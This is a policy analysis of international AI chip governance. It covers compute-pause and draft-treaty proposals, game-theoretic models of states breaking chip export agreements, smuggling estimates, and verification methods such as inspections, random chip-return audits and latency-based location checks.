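### A pause button for computing power

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes a more drastic proposal, a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop any training run above an agreed size, anywhere in the world. Its legal measures are export controls and limits on chip production. The rest of the design consists of systems for tracking chips and their users, and restrictions built into the hardware. Most of the mechanisms come from Scher and Thiergart.

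Al Ramiah and colleagues mainly add an account of the order in which the parts operate, which they compare to income tax. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold most of it in advance, and auditors later look for what is missing. For chips, governments would first agree who may buy them and how many of them factories may produce. Officials would then check customers and licences before delivery, and could seize chips or fine companies that broke the rules. Auditors would later check supply records.

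A shared list, like a tax code, sets rules but does not provide a way to check that people follow them. Ansari makes a similar point about the American controls, which depend on someone being able to verify how buyers use their chips and detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide a way to do either.

A worldwide pause needs China's participation because China both develops advanced AI and makes chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues set out what a pause would require. They do not claim that the political will exists, and they leave persuading Beijing or Washington to others.

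### Draft treaties between the United States and China

People worried about advanced AI have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development that combined elements of the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed rules on chip transfers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, would probably lead to human extinction.

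The institute's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit many existing models exceeded. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which would act only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, including licensing.

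Under Article VI of the draft, no party may sell or transfer AI chips or the machines that make them without the technical body's authorisation. The licensing policy depends on what is for sale and who is buying:

| Item | Buyer in a member state | Buyer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Executive Council must agree | Presumption of denial |
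| Other chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, and the machines for making them | No restriction | Authorisation needed |

Membership thus replaces a destination list. A country leaves the restricted group by joining, and nobody has to negotiate over its name.

A party must announce each chip transfer, even one within its own borders, at least 14 days ahead, and the technical body must approve it. A presumption of approval is weaker than a default that allows the sale, because the transfer cannot proceed if the body does nothing.

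The draft treats chip-making machines more strictly than chips because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory can keep producing them. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds a chip industry and then leaves, so they would give both founders, the United States and China, a veto over chip-making equipment everywhere in the coalition. The United States could stop ASML from selling a lithography machine to a factory in Shanghai, as it would like to do now, but China could also stop ASML from selling one to Intel in Arizona. American negotiators would find that hard to accept, and so would the Dutch, who have no guaranteed seat on the council.

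Taiwan's status is a further difficulty, because Beijing regards it as part of China, while other governments might treat it as a non-member to which they should deny export licenses by default. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States even though Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

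A buyer in a member state would have to put any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility and accept continuous monitoring there. The limit applies to the chips' combined performance, so a buyer could not avoid it by using many weaker ones. About 107 of Nvidia's H20s would exceed it on processing performance alone.

Non-members could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues hope the right to own and make chips will persuade governments to join, and they propose sanctions if it does not.

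An earlier version gave the founders less power. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about superintelligence, proposes a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and all the parties elect the other ten. Russia would have a vote but not the veto it has in the Wassenaar Arrangement. However, only one of the five main chip suppliers, the United States, would have a guaranteed seat. The later draft gives up this broader representation so that the council can act faster and both great powers can trust that they won't be outvoted.

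The voting rule makes breaches by either founder hard to deal with. If American intelligence found signs of an undeclared data centre in China, China would have to answer an inquiry within five days. But China would have to agree to any surprise inspection, and to any later council decision to order extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions, because the draft does not bar a council member from voting on its own case.

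The main deterrent is Article XII, which lets any party act on credible evidence of a breach without the council's prior consent. It recommends sanctions first but allows cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The article also covers breaches of the chip-transfer rules, so a licensing dispute could in principle lead to a military strike, but only if the evidence points to an attempt to build superintelligence.

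### Why China would join

The MIRI draft would not achieve its purpose unless China were a party. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no others did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

As a member, China could buy better chips than the H200, but this may not attract it much. If China has ordered few H200s because it prefers to build up its own industry, as Bessent suggested, it will not accept foreign inspectors in return for B200s. China would also have to give up a lot, because the draft restricts research on faster AI chips and better ways of making them, and the American veto on equipment could keep Chinese factories permanently behind TSMC.

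China's main reason to join would therefore have to be fear of superintelligence, along with confidence that the United States had stopped too. Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither government was worried enough. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that a near-disaster, public pressure or a better understanding of the risks could change this quickly, and describes a gradual route to an agreement. The two countries would begin by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would track its own chips. They would then warn each other of major training runs, test inspection methods together and negotiate binding limits.

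Shared licensing is the last step on this route. Until then, Scher and colleagues want governments to keep advanced chip production in a small group of countries, so there is less to monitor later. The existing controls against China help with this as long as they work. But they also push China to build a separate supply chain, which would give future inspectors more factories to monitor and make Chinese officials more suspicious of any American plan to limit chips.

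### An order for 100,000 chips

The designs with the clearest licensing rules compare as follows:

| | Scher and Thiergart | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Members of an AI agreement, with the United States and China as the model case | Five supplier states, then importers that qualify | United States and China, then as many others as possible |
| Items | AI chips and major components | Leading AI chips in large quantities, and advanced equipment | AI chips, equipment and, for non-members, other advanced chips |
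| Destinations | Countries on a common list | Countries without certification | Non-members, with approval also needed between members |
| Default | Allow or disallow, depending on risk | Disallow until the country qualifies | Disallow until the technical body approves |
| Who licenses | In effect, an international authority | Supplier governments, relying on the agency | The technical body, or the Executive Council for equipment |
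| What a buyer must do | Not specified | Live in a country with approved AI regulation | Live in a member state and accept monitoring |
| After a breach | Outside the survey's scope | An importing country loses access to new chips | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or, at worst, attack |

Suppose Brazil wants 100,000 H100s for a national data centre. The chips would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, and would draw around 130 megawatts by Scher and Thiergart's figures. The order slightly exceeds the three-year cap that the American AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a country that had given security assurances.

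Under Scher and Thiergart's shared controls, Brazil could buy AI chips without a licence unless it was on the common list. If Brazil was listed, the exporter would apply to the international authority for a licence. If the authority was slow to decide, the default would determine whether the exporter could ship the chips or had to hold them. Scher and Thiergart do not specify how the authority should decide.

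Under the Secure Chips Agreement, Brazil would first need a law on advanced AI and a favourable judgement from the agency. This could take a long time because the agency has not been created. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a standard form for inspections. Once certified, Brazil could use the chips to train a leading model under supervision. At half their theoretical 8-bit speed, the chips would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny.

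The pause button would add a check on cluster size. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations per second as a level where regulators might look more closely. At 16 bits, 100,000 H100s perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so Brazil would be just under that level and would cross it with about 1,100 more chips. At 8 bits, the same 100,000 chips would be far above it, so any such threshold has to specify the bit length.

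Under the MIRI draft, Brazil would have to join the coalition to buy the chips. The seller would announce the shipment, inspectors could accompany it, and the technical body would normally approve it. Brazil could use the chips to run existing models and for small, supervised training runs. It could not develop a leading model of its own, because the chips could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. The Executive Council could also cap the world's production of AI chips, so 100,000 might not be available.

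If China placed the same order, the suppliers in Belfield's proposal would refuse until an agency of American allies had certified it. In the kind of agreement Scher and Thiergart have in mind, China would help run the authority and would be very unlikely to agree to put itself on the list. Under the MIRI draft, the order would be presumed approved. The United States would then have to let Nvidia fill such orders for years while relying on China not to withdraw and keep the chips. A member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but it would already have the chips, and the other members would have to make it comply.

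## What a state gains by breaking a chip agreement

Scher and Thiergart expect a substantial risk of defection from an agreement on AI, because some parties may see a strategic benefit in violating it. A party defects when it breaks the agreement, whether secretly, openly or by leaving it. What it gains depends on its place in the chip trade. South Korea makes memory that China badly needs, Malaysia hosts data centres from which chips can leak, and Brazil would mainly be a buyer.

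### Who would defect, and for what

A supplier state defects by licensing a sale it had agreed to refuse. Its firms earn money from the sale and can charge extra because the other suppliers are still refusing. Chips smuggled into China can sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI. On 100,000 H100s, which would normally cost about $3.1 billion, that premium would be worth $1.6 to $3.1 billion, although a sale that large would push the black-market price down. The premium exists only because of the controls, so a state can earn more by breaking the agreement when the other suppliers keep it more strictly.

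A transit state can break the agreement by not enforcing it. It keeps the money its ports and data centres earn from the trade, avoids inspections that cost money and annoy investors, and can say it didn't know if anyone complains. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that a new task force would tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders have difficulty telling a government that tries and fails to stop smuggling from one that only pretends to try.

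Leaks also occur in countries that want the controls to work. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. If the United States has trouble identifying who owns its own firms' customers, other members cannot reasonably treat every leak through Malaysia as a breach by the Malaysian government.

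An importer can accept conditions to get chips, then break those conditions once the chips arrive. Brazil might promise to keep its training runs below an agreed limit, take delivery of 100,000 H100s over two years, and then exceed the limit to train a leading model. The temptation grows with each delivery, because Brazil has more chips to misuse and fewer still to come.

Finally, a party can defect openly, by leaving or by announcing a new policy. Britain did this in 1957 by abandoning the stricter embargo list for China. BIS's January 2026 decision to consider H200 sales to China would have been an open defection if the United States had promised its allies to refuse such sales. A government that defects openly doesn't have to hide the breach, but the other members can respond immediately.

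### When compliance pays

Game theorists model this temptation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have an agreement and each decides every quarter whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a payoff of R. A state that cheats while the other complies gets a higher payoff, T. Once the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both get P, which is lower than R. The weight a government gives to the next quarter compared with this one is δ. If δ is 0.9, a benefit three months from now is worth 90 per cent as much as the same benefit today.

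A state that always complies gets R every quarter, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − δ)

If it cheats and the other state finds out after k quarters, it gets T for those k quarters and P from then on:

T(1 − δ^k) ÷ (1 − δ) + δ^k P ÷ (1 − δ)

Compliance is at least as good if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

R ≥ T − δ^k (T − P)

and therefore

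δ^k ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

The right-hand side compares what a state gains each quarter by cheating with what it loses each quarter once the cheating ends. The left-hand side shrinks as discovery takes longer, because the state gives less weight to a later punishment.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, complying is worth more than cheating if the other state discovers the cheating within six quarters, but not if it takes seven. Complying is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for cheating for six quarters and 30.9 for cheating for seven.

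The result depends heavily on how patient the government is and how much it values the agreement. With T and P unchanged, the longest delay in discovery at which compliance still pays is:

| Payoff from mutual compliance | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 2 | 2 quarters | 5 quarters | 14 quarters |
| R = 3 | 6 quarters | 13 quarters | 34 quarters |
| R = 4 | 13 quarters | 27 quarters | 68 quarters |

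A government with a δ of 0.9 a quarter is quite impatient, since it values a benefit a year away at only about two-thirds of the same benefit now. Such a government might be facing an election, or might expect AI to change the balance of power within a few years.

These payoffs are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. The model also treats the two states as equals, though in a chip agreement some members would sell chips and others would buy them. It assumes that every violation is discovered and that nobody makes a false accusation. In practice, an ally might wrongly suspect Singapore of tolerating smuggling and end an agreement that both had kept.

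The most important assumption is that the agreement collapses once cheating is discovered. Collapse also hurts the members who complied, which gives them a reason to forgive. Britain suffered almost no penalty in 1957, and neither did Russia when it shipped nuclear fuel to India. If a state expects the others to carry on as before, its payoff after discovery is R instead of P. The right-hand side of the condition is then 1, and the state gains by cheating however quickly the others notice. If a state defects openly and the others respond after one quarter, the condition is 0.9 ≥ 0.5, which holds easily, so the state would do better to comply. A government that openly defects anyway probably expects the others not to respond.

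The model doesn't cover companies either. Toshiba Machine broke CoCom's rules for its own profit, and Japan suffered most of the political damage. An agreement between states deters a smuggler only if some government's police enforce it.

### Why chips make defection more tempting

In the basic model, a cheater's payoff falls to P as soon as the others find out. But a cheater that already has AI chips can keep using them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that diverted computing power is hard to track or reclaim.

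One can add this to the example. Suppose that at the moment of discovery, the chips are still worth an extra 2 a quarter to the cheater, and that this value halves every year as better chips appear. A quarter's decline then multiplies the value by 0.841, and the leftover chips are worth

2 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.841) ≈ 8.2

Without them, a cheater who is discovered would lose 4 a quarter for ever, or 40 in total. With them, the cheater loses only 31.8. Cheating for ever would gain 2 a quarter, or 20, so the condition for complying becomes δ^k ≥ 20 ÷ 31.8, or 0.63. A state is now better off complying only if the others would discover its cheating within four quarters, instead of six.

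Advanced AI could also lead states to give the future less weight. If one state got so far ahead that its rivals could never catch up, it would no longer need their cooperation or fear their penalties. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each quarter that some state gains such a lead, after which the agreement is worthless to everybody. The weight on the next quarter then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the longest tolerable delay falls to three quarters. A state also has a higher T if it thinks cheating would help it win the race.

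This argument assumes that the winner can control the AI it builds. MIRI's researchers think it can't. A government that believed them would see nothing to gain from a secret training project. Governments that agree about how powerful AI will become may therefore disagree about whether defecting is worth the risk.

### Can a state stockpile chips?

Belfield is more optimistic about holding importers to their promises, and argues that leading chips are "hard to stockpile". Importers soon need newer ones, so suppliers can punish a cheater just by refusing to sell it more chips.

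If a country has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power and receives no more chips while world capacity doubles every year, its share falls to 5 per cent after one year and 2.5 per cent after two. The starting figure is realistic, because Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share of AI computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 at about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself.

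Actual growth has been faster than a yearly doubling. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That figure covers only new chips, but if the growth continues, the total in use will eventually rise at the same rate. A cut-off state's 10 per cent share would then fall to 4 per cent after one year and 1.6 per cent after two. The state would fall behind even sooner in large training runs. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site that held the record would have 30 per cent of the new record capacity after one year and 9 per cent after two.

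A rough test for China gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, out of about 22 million worldwide. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to produce the equivalent of another 23 million in 2026. If China had added no computing power that year, its share would have fallen from 9 per cent to at most 4.4 per cent. Including Huawei's likely production raises that to about 6 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher starting total of about 2.7 million H100s, partly because it includes Western computing power that Chinese firms rent.

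But a country's existing chips do not get slower when its share of the world's chips shrinks. The 100,000 H100s that could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days could still do so three years after a cut-off, and better training methods might let them produce a stronger model with the same number of operations. Belfield's argument applies to a state that needs new chips every year to keep up with the leaders, but not to one that already has enough chips for a specific goal, such as a training run the agreement forbids.

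Components are easier to hoard. Huawei stockpiled or smuggled large amounts of foreign logic wafers and high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, which expects the company to use them up in 2026. Huawei had received some of the memory from Samsung by the end of 2024, so the stockpile softened the effect of a cut-off for about two years. The stockpile also became outdated, as Belfield would predict. Most of the Samsung memory does not fit Huawei's newest design, so the company probably put it into an older chip.

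### What China can make for itself

A cut-off hurts less if a country can make its own chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, and its most powerful one has about half the processing performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. At the upper end of the estimate's range, the share is 6 per cent.

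Epoch AI reached the figure by working out how much memory Huawei could get, because it thinks memory limits production more than anything else:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

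About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. The exact mix is uncertain, but the total matches the Wall Street Journal's report of what Huawei expected.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, reached a similar share by a different method. It assumed very high Chinese production of two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still found that Huawei would supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic, estimating that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of logic dies a year if they gave all their advanced capacity to Huawei's AI chips. Both estimates can be right, because a logic die is of limited use without fast memory beside it.

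Judging by these numbers, a memory supplier could do more damage by defecting than a country that resold a few shiploads of finished chips. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI calculates that it would rise to about 11 per cent if Huawei also obtained ten times China's own supply from abroad that year. China would still be far behind, but it would have roughly ten times as many home-made chips as it would otherwise.

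South Korea has little reason at present to break an agreement by selling memory chips to China. Demand from AI data centres is so strong that Samsung and SK Hynix can sell nearly all the memory they make to other customers at high prices. The temptation would be greater in a slump, if the companies had unsold stock and China was still willing to pay.

A Dutch defection on lithography machines would take longer to help China. Epoch AI expects the existing controls to keep China's main chipmaker, SMIC, at the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade. EUV machines would remove that limit, but SMIC would need years to install them and learn to use them, and other members would probably notice the machines long before then.

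### How many chips get through

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how well a government could hide a breach. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total and 3 per cent of the world's.

The estimate combines two methods, one of which starts from the chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations describe cases that add up to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggled chips are discovered, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median result was 530,000.

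The other method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and reached a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, while Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took much of its black-market method from CNAS.

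Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently.

Investigators who count only documented cases find far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 more chips in roughly the six months to January 2026. C4ADS is almost certain these figures understate the problem, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records. A government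 accused of defecting can deny it more easily when the figures range from millions to billions of dollars.

These estimates exclude chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet, a practice that was generally legal until November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

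The Megaspeed case shows that discovery can take a long time and remain uncertain. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that BIS saw boxed, uninstalled chips at the company's Malaysian site in late 2024 and took this as a sign that the chips might be bound for China. By this account, a Malaysian affiliate declared $4.6 billion of imports in the year from December 2024, so most of the hardware arrived after the warning. Other sources spread the same sum over several years. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. The United States did not require licences for Malaysia until November 2026, about two years after its officials saw the boxes.

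When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips the company had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If the manufacturer's audit leaves this much doubt, members of an agreement could argue for years about whether a member had broken it.

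American prosecutors acted faster against employees of the server maker Super Micro. They allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and they brought charges about ten months later, in March 2026. BIS had already put a hold on shipments to the buyer.

In the worked example, a state does better by complying if its breach would be discovered within six quarters, or within four if delivered chips keep their value for a while. The Super Micro case falls within both limits and the Megaspeed case outside both. But these limits also rest on the assumption that the other state always finds out eventually. If it finds out only with probability c, the condition for compliance becomes c × δ^k ≥ 0.5. With Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 per cent, a state does better by cheating even when discovery is immediate. At 80 per cent, it does better by complying if discovery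 takes no more than four quarters. Those rates describe smuggled chips, and a government would find it much harder to hide a licensed sale of 100,000. A transit state that ignores many small shipments is the most likely to go undetected.

### Chinese pressure on suppliers

China can also change the payoffs deliberately. Its strongest tool so far has been its control of minerals that other countries' factories need. In April 2025 it restricted exports of certain rare earths, metals used in magnets and precision machinery, and that October it greatly widened the controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). After a summit between Xi and Trump, China suspended some of the controls as part of a larger deal.

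At about the same time, the United States made a concession on its own export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended, for the duration of the truce, a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. Restrictions that don't cover affiliates leave a gap. Megaspeed's affiliate bought its servers from Aivres, an American company related to the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States had listed Inspur in 2023 but not Aivres. The suspended rule might not have covered an affiliate in the United States, but it addressed the same weakness.

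Both governments extended the arrangement in November 2026. China's suspension of controls on some rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). China also continued to suspend export controls on 16 American organisations and measures against 11 companies on its "unreliable entity list", according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The United States again suspended the rule on affiliates. Two-month extensions maintain the threat, because each side can let its restrictions return without announcing anything new.

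China's pressure on the United States has limits. The United States issued its rule against remote access to AI chips a week after China's extension, on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, The Straits Times reported. China had threatened countermeasures, but days after the rule took effect, it extended its suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). China has reasons for caution. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the American economy to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

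China can also use its market as leverage, because ASML and Japanese equipment makers depend heavily on it. It can refuse to buy even when a supplier is willing to sell. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland since Washington approved those sales in December 2025. A supplier that broke an export-control agreement in order to sell finished chips might therefore find few buyers. Lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory are more likely to sell, because China cannot yet make enough of its own.

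In the model, Chinese retaliation lowers R, the value of keeping the agreement. If it reduces R from 3 to 2 for an impatient government, a breach must be discovered within two quarters, rather than six, to deter that government from cheating. China can retaliate against one member at a time. It aimed its curbs on gallium and the other three minerals at the United States alone, and it could aim similar ones at the Netherlands or Japan and offer to lift them if that country left the agreement. The United States can bargain over minerals with its own tariffs and export controls, but a smaller supplier would have less to offer in return, apart from relaxing its chip controls.

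## Verification, chip features and penalties as ways to make an agreement hold

A member gains most from breaking a chip agreement when the breach takes a long time to discover, the other members do nothing, and the chips keep working afterwards. Governments can respond with better checks, controls built into the chips, or penalties, but each deters only some defectors. For example, inspectors who count servers in Malaysia can expose a government that ignores smuggling, but they cannot stop a supplier state from openly licensing a sale it had promised to refuse.

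### Registries and chain of custody

A chip registry records every AI chip's serial number, owner and location. It mainly puts pressure on transit states, because the other members can see which country a missing chip was in when its owner last reported it.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current American rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for chips that distributors or resellers sell on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. Belfield's chain-of-custody rule would make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, which would give a reseller in Kuala Lumpur a strong reason to check whether its customer was a shell company.

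Ansari rates registries as near-term technology, meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Getting everyone to report is harder, because the few major distributors of AI chips sell to many small resellers around the world. An American registry could cover the resellers' sales only with help from foreign governments, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that all of them would give it. An agreement has an advantage over American rules alone, since each member could require its own resellers to report. But a government that wanted to cheat could still accept false reports, so someone also has to inspect the chips.

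### Inspections of data centres and factories

Scher and Thiergart think data-centre inspections could begin immediately, because they need access but no new technology. Inspectors would count the declared chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This deters importers and transit states.

Inspectors need not count every chip. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips at a site but has secretly sent 500 of them to China. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

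1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 100 chips are missing, the inspectors must check about 300 to be equally confident. Belfield expects random audits to be enough because anyone who wants to train a leading model has to divert a great many chips, and larger diversions take fewer checks to detect.

Inspectors also have to check that the chips are real. American prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants filled a site with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check their hosts' credentials beforehand and test whether the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

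Inspections can also miss sites that nobody has declared. The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because it relied heavily on inspecting facilities. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. A state could spread a forbidden training run over several small sites, which would be hard to find individually.

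Inspectors at chip factories would deter a supplier state from secretly making extra chips. The few factories that can make advanced chips are hard to hide. Ansari notes that satellite images and electricity use can show whether one has shut down.

### Checks that could start within a year

Avellar and Grunewald's paper of September 2026 assesses ten checks that governments or companies could introduce in about a year:

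| Check | Rated effectiveness | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras in the data centre | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Replicas or swapped serial numbers |
| Location check by response time | High | Diverting chips before anyone installs them |
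| Stricter checks on customers | Medium | Hidden ownership |
| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Exporters that leave customers out of their reports |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Front companies |
| Audits of rented computing power | Medium | Splitting work among several cloud companies |

In a random return request, officials choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The deadline is meant to be too short for the owner to fetch the chip from another country. Data centres already replace broken chips, so removing one is routine, and BIS could lend a substitute. In a shared agreement, members might prefer a neutral office to an American embassy.

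An auditor can work out how much computing a customer did on rented chips from the cloud company's billing records and usage logs, without seeing the customer's code. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time. A customer that ran 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed would perform about 10²⁴ operations, which is the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

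BIS does not have the staff to do all this. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 financial year, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They would give much of the work to exporters and independent auditors, but no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

They acknowledge that most of their checks rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner, who could supply false documents. They also based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the checks. Their main argument is that a smuggler has to get past several checks at once. If three independent checks each catch half of all violations, together they catch 87.5 per cent. That would be enough to deter the state in the earlier example from cheating, if discovery came within five quarters.

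This argument works better against smugglers than against governments. A government that supports the diversion can influence customs officers, company registers and data-centre staff, so the checks would no longer be independent. It can also refuse to let inspectors in. The other members would then know that something was wrong, but not how many chips were missing.

### Locating a chip by its response time

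A chip can help prove where it is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of delay.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least

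2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

The chip cannot be in Shenzhen. A smuggler could not get round this with a faster connection, because even at the speed of light in a vacuum the round trip would take about 17 milliseconds. (Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip moved from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but it would be tens of milliseconds, which is much easier to measure.)

A slow reply proves much less. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Johor with a poor network connection. The check can therefore rule out that a chip is in China, but can't confirm that it is there. Even ruling China out becomes difficult near the border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds.

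The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. Ansari, citing the study they rely on, gives a total of under $1 million over several years. Even the highest figure is about the price of 400 H100s. A simple version has worked on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own version for its newer Blackwell chips.

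However, the method works only for chips that are installed and online. The boxed chips that American officials saw at Megaspeed's Malaysian site could not have replied, though the lack of a reply might have prompted questions sooner. The method also does not show who is using a chip, so chips in Johor that a Chinese company rents over the internet pass the test.

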